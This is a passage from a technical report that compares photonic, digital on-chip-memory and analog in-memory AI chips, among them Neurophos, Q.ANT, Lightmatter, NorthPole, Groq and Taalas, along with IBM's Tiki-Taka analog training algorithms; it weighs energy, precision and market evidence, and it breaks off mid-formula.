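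Holding the weights must also take almost no power. Heaters that draw 10 milliwatts each are tolerable in a small mesh, but a million of them would draw 10 kilowatts. The layer must also fill the array, since a layer of 100 by 100 weights gets at best the efficiency of N = 100, however large the chip is. Natalino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware*, put photonic hardware generally at no more than 7 to 8 bits of precision at its current maturity. A converter that reads a sum of 1,000 products also has the same rounding problem as EnCharge's.

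### Large matrices, small models and idle lasers

Llama 3.2 3B fits on a phone, and its layers are 3,072 numbers wide, enough to fill a 1,000 by 1,000 array several times over, so matrix size alone doesn't rule out the edge. The problem is that T is only 1 when a phone generates an answer for one user, compared with 500 when a data centre batches 500 users. A long prompt also gives the phone a large T, but only while the phone processes the prompt.

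The small vision and audio models that suit edge devices also can't keep a large optical array busy. A 1,000 by 1,000 array running at 56 GHz, Neurophos's target speed, would perform 56,000 trillion multiply-adds per second. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, needs about 4 billion per picture, so a camera taking 30 pictures per second would occupy the array for about two millionths of the time. The laser and temperature control would draw power the rest of the time too, unless the device could switch them off and on very quickly.

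The scaling argument clearly favours data centres over edge devices, but it separates inference from training less sharply. A training step can send millions of tokens through a matrix before it changes the weights, which makes T very large. The bigger obstacle to training is precision, since more than 8 bits is hard to achieve on photonic hardware.

### Neurophos and the million-element array

Neurophos's planned chip, the Tulkas T100, has a single array of 1,000 by 1,000 elements that runs at about 56 GHz, according to Jacobs in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*. The company projects 470 petaOPS (470,000 TOPS) with 4-bit numbers at 1 to 2 kilowatts, or 235 to 470 TOPS per watt. The chip would have 768 GB of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 1.5 trillion 4-bit weights.

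An array this large needs very small modulators. Patrick Bowen, the chief executive, says standard modulators are about 2 millimetres long and Neurophos's are roughly 10,000 times smaller. The company makes them from metamaterials, which have patterns finer than the wavelength of the light. The array covers about 25 square millimetres, so each element occupies a square 5 micrometres on a side. By Bowen's ratio, the same array made from standard modulators would cover a quarter of a square metre. He told Verdict that "both efficiency and raw speed improve as we scale up" (*Neurophos raises $110m in Series A for exaflop-scale photonic AI chips*), as the formula 2E/N predicts.

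The projected speed of 470 petaOPS is harder to reconstruct. A million elements at 56 GHz perform 112 petaOPS, counting multiplication and addition separately, which is less than a quarter of the projection. Four arrays of 1,024 by 1,024 would give almost exactly 470. Neurophos may be counting on four colours of light in the same array, or some other fourfold gain, but Jacobs reports only one array per die and doesn't explain the difference.

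The power figure also depends on efficient converters. If the fourfold gain requires four times as many inputs and outputs, the chip has to make about 460 trillion conversions per second. Even if conversion used all of the chip's 1 to 2 kilowatts, each conversion could use only 2.2 to 4.4 picojoules, well under the 10 picojoules assumed above. Memory and digital circuits need some of that power, although Jacobs reports that conversion takes most of it. Four-bit inputs help because lower-precision converters use less energy.

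Neurophos wants to start with prefill, the phase in which a language model reads its prompt. This is sensible because the array goes through weights extremely fast. A million 4-bit weights occupy half a megabyte. With a 10,000-token prompt, a 56 GHz array finishes with those weights in 0.18 microseconds and needs the next half megabyte, so it must read 2.8 terabytes per second. An H100's memory supplies about 3.35 terabytes per second. With a 1,000-token prompt, the array would need 28 terabytes per second unless the system processed several prompts together. With memory as fast as the H100's, the array would be busy about 0.01% of the time when generating an answer for a single user.

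Supplying a thousand 4-bit inputs at 56 GHz takes another 28 terabytes per second, which has to come from memory on the chip. Neurophos's engineers have had to surround the optical core with SRAM and digital vector units to keep it supplied, a part of the design they call "the boondoggle".

Bowen imagines placing a rack of 256 Tulkas chips beside a rack of NVIDIA GPUs. At 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the Tulkas rack would draw roughly 260 to 510 kilowatts. NVIDIA has also designed a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, so Neurophos should expect competition in this market.

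### What Neurophos has made so far

Bowen said in January 2026 that Neurophos had received its first silicon in May 2025, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-расчёты — в OPU*. A factory made it with a standard process for digital chips. This is good evidence that Neurophos won't need a special factory, but it doesn't show that a million modulators can multiply accurately at 56 GHz.

TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* describes engineers testing a proof-of-concept chip to check the claimed density and power. The 470 petaOPS, the 1 to 2 kilowatts and the tenfold lead over NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs are projections. ServerNews reports a company claim of up to 100 times the performance and efficiency of today's leading chips, which is hard to reconcile with that tenfold lead.

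Jacobs gives 2028 as the earliest shipping date, with thousands of chips at first, not tens of thousands. TechRadar reports that full production won't start until the middle of that year. In April 2026, Neurophos (2026) announced that it had nearly tripled its staff since January and expected to double it by the end of the year, but gave no product date. The company has raised $118 million, including a $110 million round led by Gates Frontier, Bill Gates's investment firm. Microsoft's venture fund also took part in that round.

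### Q.ANT's bet on nonlinear functions

Q.ANT takes a different approach, concentrating on nonlinear functions such as cosines and square roots, whose outputs aren't proportional to their inputs. Digital chips need long sequences of steps or many transistors to compute these. According to the company's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026), an 8-bit square root takes about 7,700 transistors digitally, or one optical element. Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, told Harold in *Executive interview* that "we are not building a vector-matrix machine" and that he would still choose a GPU for heavy matrix multiplication.

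Light might be good at some calculations. For example, the share of light that a modulator passes follows a cosine curve as the voltage changes, so a chip can compute a cosine by applying a voltage and measuring the brightness. Q.ANT's hardware performs this operation, among others, directly. Its modulators are made from lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change with an electric field, so they don't need heaters, which use power and give off heat.

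Förtsch makes the larger claim that networks made of such functions need much less data. He told Harold that a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of its functions as well as its weights, can reduce the data for image generation by a factor of 50. In Q.ANT's more modest published example, the network reconstructs an image with about 10,000 parameters and 250 million operations, compared with 20,000 and 670 million for a linear network on an ordinary processor.

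In another Q.ANT comparison, a nonlinear network runs 45 times slower than a linear one on an ordinary processor but 1.5 times faster than a linear one on Q.ANT's card. This suggests nonlinear functions add little to the card's running time. The comparison doesn't show that the card is faster than the ordinary processor, because Q.ANT scales the linear network's time to 1 on both machines.

The card performs 8 GOPS, or 8 billion operations per second, at 150 watts. This is about 0.00005 TOPS per watt, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the H100's figure. A nonlinear operation does more computation than an addition, and Q.ANT says a single optical step can replace thousands of digital ones. If every step replaced 5,000, the GPU's peak efficiency would still be about 20 times the card's. Peddie, in *Remember optical computing?*, gives 30 watts instead of 150, perhaps for the chip without the rest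 of the card, which would reduce the difference to about fourfold.

### The language model at SC26

In November 2026, Q.ANT (2026) unveiled a new version of its processor, the NPU Gen 2+, at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago. The company ran a large language model on it together with an AMD GPU. The photonic chip calculated Fourier transforms, which replaced one computationally intensive part of the model's attention mechanism, the step that relates tokens to one another.

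A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Every output depends on every input, so the transform can carry information between tokens, as attention does. But it always mixes the tokens in the same way, whereas ordinary attention mixes them according to what they mean. A model that uses the transform in place of attention may therefore lose some accuracy or need retraining.

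Probably only a small part of the model ran optically. Even in a 10,000-token conversation, comparing tokens takes less than a third of a standard model's arithmetic, so most of the work would have stayed on the GPU.

The Fourier transform satisfies one condition of the scaling argument because its matrix never changes. But it is an awkward choice for saving energy, because digital chips can compute it with far fewer multiplications than an ordinary matrix requires. Multiplying 1,024 numbers by the full Fourier matrix takes about a million multiplications, while the fast Fourier transform needs only 5,120. An optical version makes at least 2,048 conversions, so each conversion replaces about 2.5 digital multiplications, compared with 512 if the digital chip had to use the full matrix. Optics might still use less energy, because these are multiplications of complex numbers, which take several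 ordinary ones each, and GPUs rarely reach their peak speed on this task. However, the saving would be much smaller than on an ordinary matrix.

*ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that Q.ANT's announcement gave no comparative figures for speed or energy. The demonstration shows that the combination works, but not that it improves on the GPU alone. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027 that will combine the new processor with the previous generation. Förtsch has acknowledged that the return on investment for language-model inference remains elusive, according to Peddie's earlier article.

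### Fifty times faster than what?

Q.ANT's publicity contains several large multiples, and they compare different things.

| Claim | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times the throughput in matrix multiplication | Q.ANT's own first-generation card | measured at a supercomputing centre |
| 25 times faster on ResNet-18, a small image network | Q.ANT's own first-generation card | measured at the same centre |
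| 6 times less energy for typical workloads | Q.ANT's own first-generation card | measured at the same centre |
| 30 times the energy efficiency | classical processors, for matrix operations in the photonic circuit alone | target |
| 4 to 5 times less energy | a whole system with and without photonic processors | simulated |

The measurements come from the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, and Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) states that they compare the company's second generation with its first. The fiftyfold gain can't be an advantage over conventional electronics, as Peddie describes it, because the card performs 8 billion operations per second and an H100 performs around a thousand trillion. In June, Q.ANT (2026) gave the thirtyfold figure as a target for the optical part only, excluding the converters and memory.

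The fourfold to fivefold saving is the most useful figure for a buyer, because it covers the conventional processors too. According to iXBT's *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), Förtsch stressed that nobody has yet demonstrated this saving on real hardware.

Q.ANT has customers. The Leibniz centre and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre run its processors, and the German cloud provider IONOS has installed them for a pilot in which more than 30 engineering teams are developing models. The Leibniz centre had first-generation cards before it took second-generation ones, which makes it close to a repeat customer. But the centre exists partly to try out new hardware, and Germany's research ministry supported the project, so the purchase is weak evidence of ordinary commercial demand.

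All these installations are in data centres, so they count against the prediction that unconventional chips will reach the edge first. The server would be hard to put anywhere else because it weighs about 39 kilograms without cards and operates only between 15 and 30°C. Q.ANT also names robotics as a promising use, but a robot that works outdoors would need a very different machine.

The installations fit the prediction about inference better. Q.ANT's software library provides the forward pass for several types of layer, and its largest published example is a trained image-generating model with 59 million parameters. The company expects its hardware to speed up training eventually, though.

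### Lightmatter's turn from computing to links

The best peer-reviewed evidence for a photonic processor comes from Lightmatter, an American company whose paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Its processor ran a ResNet image network and transformers, the type of network behind language models. Peddie notes that the models needed no modification. The chip uses a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale, which helps keep the results close to those of digital hardware.

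Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 TOPS on 78 watts of electrical power plus 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 TOPS per watt. An H100 reaches about 1.4 TOPS per watt with ordinary 16-bit numbers. The 78 watts are for the processor alone, so a complete server with its memory would draw more. Lightmatter showed that a photonic processor can run standard models accurately, but not that it uses less energy than a GPU already on sale.

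Lightmatter isn't selling this processor. The foreword to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), published with the results, calls the work a look at what may come tomorrow, and says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips, which the company is fully committed to solving. The products Lightmatter (2026) unveiled in October 2026 were optical links and the laser modules that power them. Förtsch gave Harold a blunter explanation, that Lightmatter "had not succeeded in building its first processor", though he is a competitor.

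Connecting chips with light is an easier business than computing with it. A link carries ones and zeros, so it tolerates a little noise and doesn't need to distinguish hundreds of brightness levels. Electrical wires lose more energy as distance and speed increase, so customers with very large clusters already need an alternative. Peddie puts Lightmatter's valuation at $4.4 billion and reports that the chipmaker Marvell paid $3.25 billion for Celestial AI, another maker of optical links. He counts roughly six companies that compute with light and at least ten that use it to connect chips.

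### Signals that arrive as light or radio

The case for photonics at the edge is strongest when the device hasn't yet digitised the signal. In the scaling argument, half of the conversion overhead comes from turning digital inputs into light. In a camera or an optical fibre link, the signal already arrives as light, so an optical layer in front of the detector could skip that half. The layer could also reduce the number of outputs by condensing the image into, for example, 100 features, which would need only 100 readings per frame instead of one for each of a sensor's 307,200 pixels.

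For an ordinary camera, the saving is tiny. At 10 picojoules per conversion and 30 frames per second, digitising every pixel takes less than a tenth of a milliwatt. The saving is much larger for fast signals. A radio receiver that covers 10 GHz of spectrum has to take at least 20 billion samples per second, which uses 0.2 watts at the same energy per conversion. An array of 64 antennas, each with its own such receiver, would need nearly 13 watts to digitise its signals before any AI processing.

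A photonic processor could transfer the 64 radio signals onto beams of light, combine and filter them, and digitise only the result. If that result were a million numbers per second, digitising it would take about 10 microwatts. The laser and the 64 input modulators would still need power, but if they used 3 watts, the system would save about 10 watts. Military radar, satellites and mobile-phone masts have signals like these and can also benefit from the short delay, since light crosses a one-centimetre chip in about a tenth of a nanosecond.

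Natalino and colleagues point out that a GPU can load a different model within seconds, while analog and photonic devices have no clear programming procedures and may need lengthy calibration. This is another weakness that matters less in a receiver that does the same job for years.

The niche is narrow, though. Engineers already use cheap electronic filters to select part of a radio band before digitising it, so light is worth using only when the receiver needs the whole band at once. Bright sunlight or a cold night would also disrupt a photonic circuit that needs a steady temperature. Natalino and colleagues consider analog hardware promising for edge computing because of its efficiency, but note that several of the published figures come from small or partial demonstrations and some are only projections. The edge sites they describe include small data centres close to users. A photonic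 card might well be installed in a server rack at one of these sites sooner than in a phone or a drone.

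## NorthPole and Groq: data-centre inference from on-chip memory

IBM's research chip NorthPole and the chips of Groq, an American start-up, are digital, so they avoid the noise and drift of analog and photonic hardware. They hold a model's weights in SRAM on the processor itself, whereas a GPU reads them from separate memory chips. Both companies run language models on these chips in data centres, so the chips are a good test of whether hardware unlike a GPU has to enter the market through edge inference.

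### How on-chip memory speeds up decode

On-chip memory is fast because a processor can read many small blocks of it at once over short wires. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a chip with 256 cores, each with about 0.75 MB of memory beside its arithmetic circuits. Each core reads only about 50 GB per second, less than a flagship phone's memory supplies, but together they read 13 TB per second, nearly four times as much as an H100.

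A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights occupies 4 GB. Reading those weights once at 13 TB per second takes 0.31 milliseconds, which limits decode to about 3,250 tokens per second for one user, compared with 838 on an H100.

On-chip memory also saves energy, as it does in BrainChip's AKD1500, because the chip avoids costly reads from a separate memory.

### Twenty chips for one small model

SRAM is bulky, so each chip holds very little. If a chip has room for 200 MB, the 8-billion-weight model needs

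8 × 10⁹ weights × 4 bits = 4,000 MB, and 4,000 / 200 = 20 chips

for its weights alone. The key-value cache needs room too. By Patel and Singh's figures, a 4,096-token conversation with Llama 3 8B takes 537 MB at 16 bits per number, so a 2,048-token one at 8 bits takes about 134 MB. Serving 28 such conversations at once would add 3.8 GB, or another 19 chips.

The usual way to split the model is to give each chip a few consecutive layers, so that each chip passes only its last layer's output to the next chip. An output of 4,096 8-bit numbers is about 4 KB per token, which an ordinary server connection can easily carry.

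With one user, though, 19 of the 20 chips are idle at any moment. Keeping them all busy takes 20 users, so that each chip can work on a different person's token. The design therefore suits a data centre but not a phone. Engineers can also split each layer across several chips so that they all work on the same token, but those chips then have to exchange results at every layer.

Cerebras, another American company, largely avoids the split by making a single chip from most of a silicon wafer. According to Willison (2024), the chip has 57 times the area of an H100 and 44 GB of on-chip memory, enough for the whole 8-billion-weight model even at 16 bits per weight.

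### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

NorthPole descends from TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM introduced in 2014. TrueNorth had a million spiking units across 4,096 small cores and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Dharmendra Modha led the work on both chips. Like TrueNorth, NorthPole gives every core its own memory, but it does ordinary matrix arithmetic on small whole numbers instead of sending spikes. Unlike BrainChip's and Intel's event-driven chips, it does the same work whether or not the input changes.

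Modha and colleagues presented NorthPole in *Science* in 2023. On the image network ResNet-50, they reported 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made in a comparable 12-nanometre process. By then, NVIDIA was already selling the H100, which is made in a much newer process. ResNet-50 also suits NorthPole unusually well, because its 26 million weights fit easily on one chip.

Language models need many more chips. DeBole and colleagues give results for two of IBM's Granite models, each with 28 simultaneous users:

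| | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole cards | 16, in one server | 84, in six servers |
| Time per token for each user | under 1 millisecond | 2.8 milliseconds |
| Total output | 28,356 tokens per second | 10,341 tokens per second |
| Measured power | 672 W (cards only) | 10.0 kW (whole system) |
| Energy per token (calculated) | 0.024 J (cards only) | 0.97 J |

The larger model takes 84 cards instead of 20 because IBM gives each of the model's 40 layers two cards and the output layer four. The cards also hold each user's cache, so doubling the conversation length to 4,096 tokens cuts the number of users the system can serve from 28 to 14. Each user's token occupies one step of an 81-step pipeline at a time, so 28 users keep only about a third of the steps busy. More users would fill the idle cards, but their caches wouldn't fit.

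This helps explain why the smaller model uses so much less energy per token. Including the 615 watts that an idle server draws raises its energy use to only about 0.045 joules per token, a twentieth of the larger model's. Its 28 users can keep all 16 cards busy, and it stores activations and cache in 4 bits instead of 8.

DeBole and colleagues give no GPU baseline for speed or power. An H100 serving 32 users with a 7-billion-weight model needs about 0.07 joules per token by the estimate used for EnCharge's card, or 0.14 after doubling for the server and cooling. NorthPole's 0.97 joules is about seven times the higher figure. The comparison favours the GPU, since its figure comes from ratings and NorthPole's from a working system, but it provides no evidence of an energy saving on the larger model. NorthPole appears to do better on speed, giving each user about 357 tokens per second, slightly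 more than the H100's theoretical limit of about 330 at that batch size.

IBM compared the accuracy of the compressed model on NorthPole with that of the original 16-bit model. Across 19 tests, the compressed model averaged 56.8 and the original 56.4. The full rack holds 288 cards, runs three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on about 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. IBM still calls the system a research prototype, so it isn't yet a commercial success in data centres.

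### Why NorthPole cannot train

IBM designed NorthPole only for the forward pass. Its software loads the weights before inference starts and leaves them unchanged. The chip can handle 16-bit floating-point numbers, so precision is not the only obstacle to training on it.

Memory is a bigger obstacle to training on these chips. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 128 GB, which would fill 640 chips with 200 MB each, not counting activations.

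IBM therefore prepared the 8-billion-weight model on eight H100 GPUs. After rounding the weights to 4 bits, it retrained the model for up to two weeks to recover the lost accuracy. The 128,000 training steps covered about 17 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Even this small amount of training ran on GPUs, which is consistent with the prediction that new hardware will be used for inference before training.

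### Groq: a licence that looks like a purchase

Groq has built chips for inference since 2016, according to RTTNews' *Groq Enters Into A Non-exclusive Licensing Agreement With Nvidia For Inference Technology*. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, previously worked on Google's AI chips. Groq's first language processing unit (LPU) holds 230 MB of SRAM, so it too must spread a model over many chips. A compiler fixes the timing of every step in advance to help the chips work together without waiting for one another. Xu and colleagues write that such designs have predictable response times but still use a lot of energy because they read so much data for every token. Groq sells access to its hardware through an online service, GroqCloud, so customers don't need to install an unfamiliar chip.

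Groq announced a non-exclusive licensing deal with NVIDIA, under which Ross would join NVIDIA along with Groq's president and other staff. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive and keep GroqCloud running. NVIDIA also called the deal a non-exclusive licensing agreement in its results two months later. An early press report, linked in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025), had said that NVIDIA would buy Groq for about $20 billion.

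NVIDIA paid $13.0 billion for the deal at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, according to its annual filing, as reported in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It recorded $2.5 billion of this as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. American accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company takes over a business, so NVIDIA's accounts treat the deal much like a purchase, although it is legally a licence.

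SiliconANGLE reports that NVIDIA unveiled the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026. NVIDIA's inference product, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production by late August, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026). Factories were making it in quantity, but customers may not yet have been using it widely. The eight months between the deal and full production were too short to design such a chip from scratch, so Groq had probably done much of the work beforehand.

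Groq reached this point without first building an edge business. NVIDIA may have paid partly for Groq's engineers, or to keep them from a competitor, but it also used Groq's technology in a product. Groq's case is the clearest evidence so far that a chip unlike a GPU can enter the market through data-centre inference.

### Taalas: a model built into the chip

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, goes further than Groq by making the weights a permanent part of the chip. Its first chip, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* explains that the weights sit in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing.

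Fixed weights take up much less space than weights stored in SRAM. According to Taalas, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven per weight, including all the arithmetic circuits. SRAM needs 24 transistors just to store a 4-bit weight. The whole model therefore fits on one chip of 815 square millimetres, about the size of a NorthPole chip.

| System | Chips per copy of the model | Tokens per second for each user |
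|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, Granite 3.3 8B | 84 | about 357 |
| Cerebras, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1, nearly the size of a wafer | about 1,800 |
| Taalas HC1, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | about 17,000 |

Taalas measured the speed itself, using prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. A conventional chip that read 4 GB of weights for every token would need 68 TB per second of bandwidth to match it, about 20 times the H100's. Futurum puts the HC1's power at around 200 watts, which works out to 0.012 joules per token. The whole server draws 2.5 kilowatts, which would be 0.15 joules per token if it ran only one chip.

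Replacing the model means making a new chip, which takes about two months according to iXBT's *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), while a GPU can load a new model within seconds. Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into the HC1, was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. *Taalas HC1*, from the newsletter kaitchup, estimates the chip's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens, a thirteenth of what Cerebras charged, although this compares a cost with a selling price. Replacing the chip every year instead of every five years would make the hardware part of that cost five times as high, unless the estimate already allows for this.

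Owners can adjust the model a little. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the chip supports low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that owners can change. If W is the fixed matrix, the layer computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are narrow matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W has 16.8 million weights, while A and B with 16 rows and 16 columns respectively have 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. That may be enough to teach the model a company's product names or writing style, but it won't turn an old model into a new one.

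Larger models make replacement harder. Taalas has simulated DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on several chips. At the HC1's 8 billion weights per chip, the model would need 84 chips, each with a different pattern, and a new version could make them all obsolete.

AMD (2026), NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, announced in August that it would buy Taalas. By November it had completed the purchase, for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on later conditions. AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs but hasn't named a product or a date. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models.

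Fixed weights might eventually suit edge devices too. If the HC1's power fell in proportion to its speed, 20 tokens per second would take about a quarter of a watt. The actual power would be higher, because transistors leak current even when idle. The HC1's area of 815 square millimetres is also far too large for a phone. Outdated models would be a bigger problem than in data centres, since few people would replace a car or a robot to get a newer AI model.

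### How much this says about analog and optical chips

Skeptics of analog and photonic hardware can argue that digital chips need no new device physics. NorthPole and the HC1 use established manufacturing processes, and digital arithmetic gives the same result every time. Models needed retraining for NorthPole only to cope with rounding. Analog chips also need converters and calibration, and their devices are imperfect, as Xu and colleagues describe.

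The reply is right about accuracy, because Groq's deal does not show whether a noisy chip can run a language model well enough. But many makers of unconventional chips also have to persuade customers to trust new hardware and software. Groq has shown that a company can do this in data centres by renting out its chips, and an analog or photonic company could copy that approach.

Digital on-chip memory also competes with analog in-memory computing. Both avoid moving the weights, so analog's advantage would have to come from more efficient arithmetic. Each token of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 billion operations, or about 0.003 joules at the 5 TOPS per watt of the older digital multiplier in the EnCharge comparison. That is only 0.3% of the energy NorthPole's system uses per token, so more efficient arithmetic would save very little there. It could be up to a quarter of the HC1's 0.012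 joules per token, so analog arithmetic could save a larger share in a chip whose design has already eliminated most of the other energy use.

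## IBM's attempts to train models on analog memory

IBM trained the models for its HERMES and NorthPole chips on digital hardware, but its researchers have spent about ten years trying to train models inside analog memory. Their success would challenge the prediction that analog hardware will be used for inference first. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* that training typically takes orders of magnitude more computation than inference, so it has more to gain from efficient hardware.

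### How one grid could do all three steps

During training, a crossbar, the grid of memory cells in an analog chip, runs the forward pass the same way it runs inference, with inputs on the rows and outputs on the columns. For the backward pass, the chip applies the error signals e to the columns and reads the currents on the rows, which gives Wᵀe, the transposed weight matrix times the errors. Both passes use the same cells, so the chip doesn't have to copy or rearrange the weights.

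The update has to change each weight in proportion to its row's input multiplied by its column's error. In 2016, Tayfun Gokmen and Yurii Vlasov of IBM proposed doing this with short voltage pulses. The chip sends random pulses along each row at a rate set by the input and along each column at a rate set by the error. A cell changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse arrive together. For example, with an input of 0.5 and an error of 0.4, pulses arrive in 50% of the time slots on the row and 40% on the column. They coincide in 20% of the slots on average, matching the product of 0.5 and 0.4.

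All the cells change at once, so the update is fast. For a grid of 512 by 512 cells, Rasch and colleagues estimate that the update takes about 31 nanoseconds per training example, compared with about 3,000 nanoseconds if a digital circuit calculates the changes.

### Why equal and opposite corrections don't cancel

The pulse method works only if a cell takes equal steps up and down. According to IBM Research's *The future of analog AI hardware*, no memory device with such perfect symmetry exists. In a typical cell, pulses have less effect as the conductance approaches its upper or lower limit and more effect when they push it back towards the middle. Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, describe this with the formula

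new w = w + Δ − |Δ| × w/τ

where Δ is the correction that the training algorithm asks for and τ is the largest value the weight can reach.

If τ is 1 and the weight is 0.5, a correction of +0.1 raises the weight by only 0.05, to 0.55. A correction of −0.1 then lowers it by 0.155, to 0.395. The two corrections should have cancelled, but the weight ends up 0.105 too low. Ten such pairs reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.015. The weight drifts towards zero because that is the cell's symmetry point, the value at which up and down steps are equal.

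Opposing corrections are normal in training, because different examples pull a weight in different directions. Suppose the best value is 0.5, and each example asks for a correction proportional to 0.5 − w, plus or minus 1, with both signs equally common. On digital hardware, the disagreements average out and the weight settles around 0.5. On the analog cell, they also produce a pull towards zero, equal to the average size of the corrections (1) times w/τ. With τ = 1, the two pulls balance when

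0.5 − w = w

so the weight settles at 0.25, half the correct value.

Smaller steps don't help, because the step size multiplies both sides of the equation. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly halved the step size in a simulation, the final error kept shrinking on digital hardware but not on analog hardware.

Many cells also have too few levels for fine corrections. In *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*, Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) measured 25 resistive memory cells and found an average of 8.8 levels. If the weights run from −1 to 1, one pulse changes the weight stored in such a cell by roughly 0.2, far more than a typical correction.

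### Tiki-Taka: one array for corrections, another for weights

IBM's main answer is a family of algorithms called Tiki-Taka, after the short-passing style of Spain's national football team. The basic version works as follows:

1. The chip runs the forward and backward passes on the weight array.
2. It sends the update pulses to a separate gradient array, whose cells start at their symmetry points.
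3. Every few examples, it reads part of the gradient array and subtracts a reference value for each cell, namely its reading at the symmetry point.
4. It adjusts the weight array slightly in the direction of the result.

Asymmetry now helps training. When examples push the cells of the gradient array in opposite directions, the asymmetry pulls the cells back to their symmetry points. These points count as zero after the subtraction, which is the correct value when the corrections cancel. When most examples push in the same direction, the cells move away from zero and the chip passes the correction on.

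Ordinary analog training pushes a weight towards zero even when the weight is already correct. In the formula by Wu and colleagues, the average push per step is α × (average size of the noise) × w/τ, where α is the step size. Tiki-Taka multiplies this push by β, the step size of its gradient array, if that array starts at zero. With α and β both 0.01, an average noise size of 1 and w/τ of 0.5, Tiki-Taka reduces the push from 0.005 to 0.00005.

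### What the theorem proves

The two main results Wu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference concern the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error. The gradient is zero when small changes to the weights no longer improve the model.

Their first result is that ordinary gradient descent on analog cells can leave an average squared gradient of about 4σ²S, however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and near the final weights

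S ≈ (w²/τ²) / (1 − w²/τ²)

where w is the size of the largest weight. S is 0.33 if that weight sits at half its limit and 0.01 if it sits at a tenth. Wu and colleagues also constructed a case in which the remaining error really is this large, so a better proof could not remove it.

They then proved that Tiki-Taka's average squared gradient falls to zero in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of training steps, so a hundred times as many steps makes it ten times smaller. Digital gradient descent converges at the same rate, apart from a constant factor. With either method, a zero gradient doesn't guarantee the best possible model.

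The proof assumes that every cell follows the formula above and has its symmetry point at exactly zero. It also assumes that there is always some noise, because noise pulls the gradient array back to zero. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) extends the analysis to cells with other response curves, but real cells also have symmetry points that differ from cell to cell and move over time.

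In simulations with handwritten digits, Tiki-Taka came within one percentage point of digital accuracy. Ordinary analog gradient descent lost more than six points on one of the two networks tested. On larger image networks, Tiki-Taka roughly matched digital training, but only the last layer was analog, so those tests provide little evidence about training a whole model on analog memory.

### What the newer versions repair

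The original Tiki-Taka needs cells with about 1,000 levels, according to Lee and colleagues. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* introduced a second version, TTv2, which adds a digital store between the two arrays. The store sums readings from the gradient array and sends a pulse to the weight array only when a weight's total crosses a threshold. Random errors largely cancel before they reach the weights, so cells with tens of levels are enough.

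TTv2 still needs an accurate reference for every cell. When Rasch and colleagues simulated cells with 20 levels, reference errors of 5% of the weight range raised the average error in the trained weights from about 5% to 9%. Engineers usually miss their target by at least 5–10% when they program resistive memory, so TTv2 would perform poorly on real chips.

A third version, c-TTv2, regularly reverses the sign of the corrections it sends to the gradient array and reverses it back when reading. Suppose the true correction is −0.2 and a bad reference adds 0.7 to every reading. The normal reading is 0.5, which has the wrong sign. With the sign reversed, the array holds +0.2 and the reading is 0.9, which becomes −0.9 when the sign is reversed back. The two results add up to −0.4, twice the true correction, so the reference error cancels out. The method tolerates reference errors of up to about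 25% of the range, but large ones slow down learning.

The newest version in the main family, AGAD, removes the stored analog reference altogether. It keeps a running average of each gradient cell's recent readings in digital memory and uses that average as the reference. Each time it reads the cell, it calculates

new average = (1 − b) × old average + b × new reading

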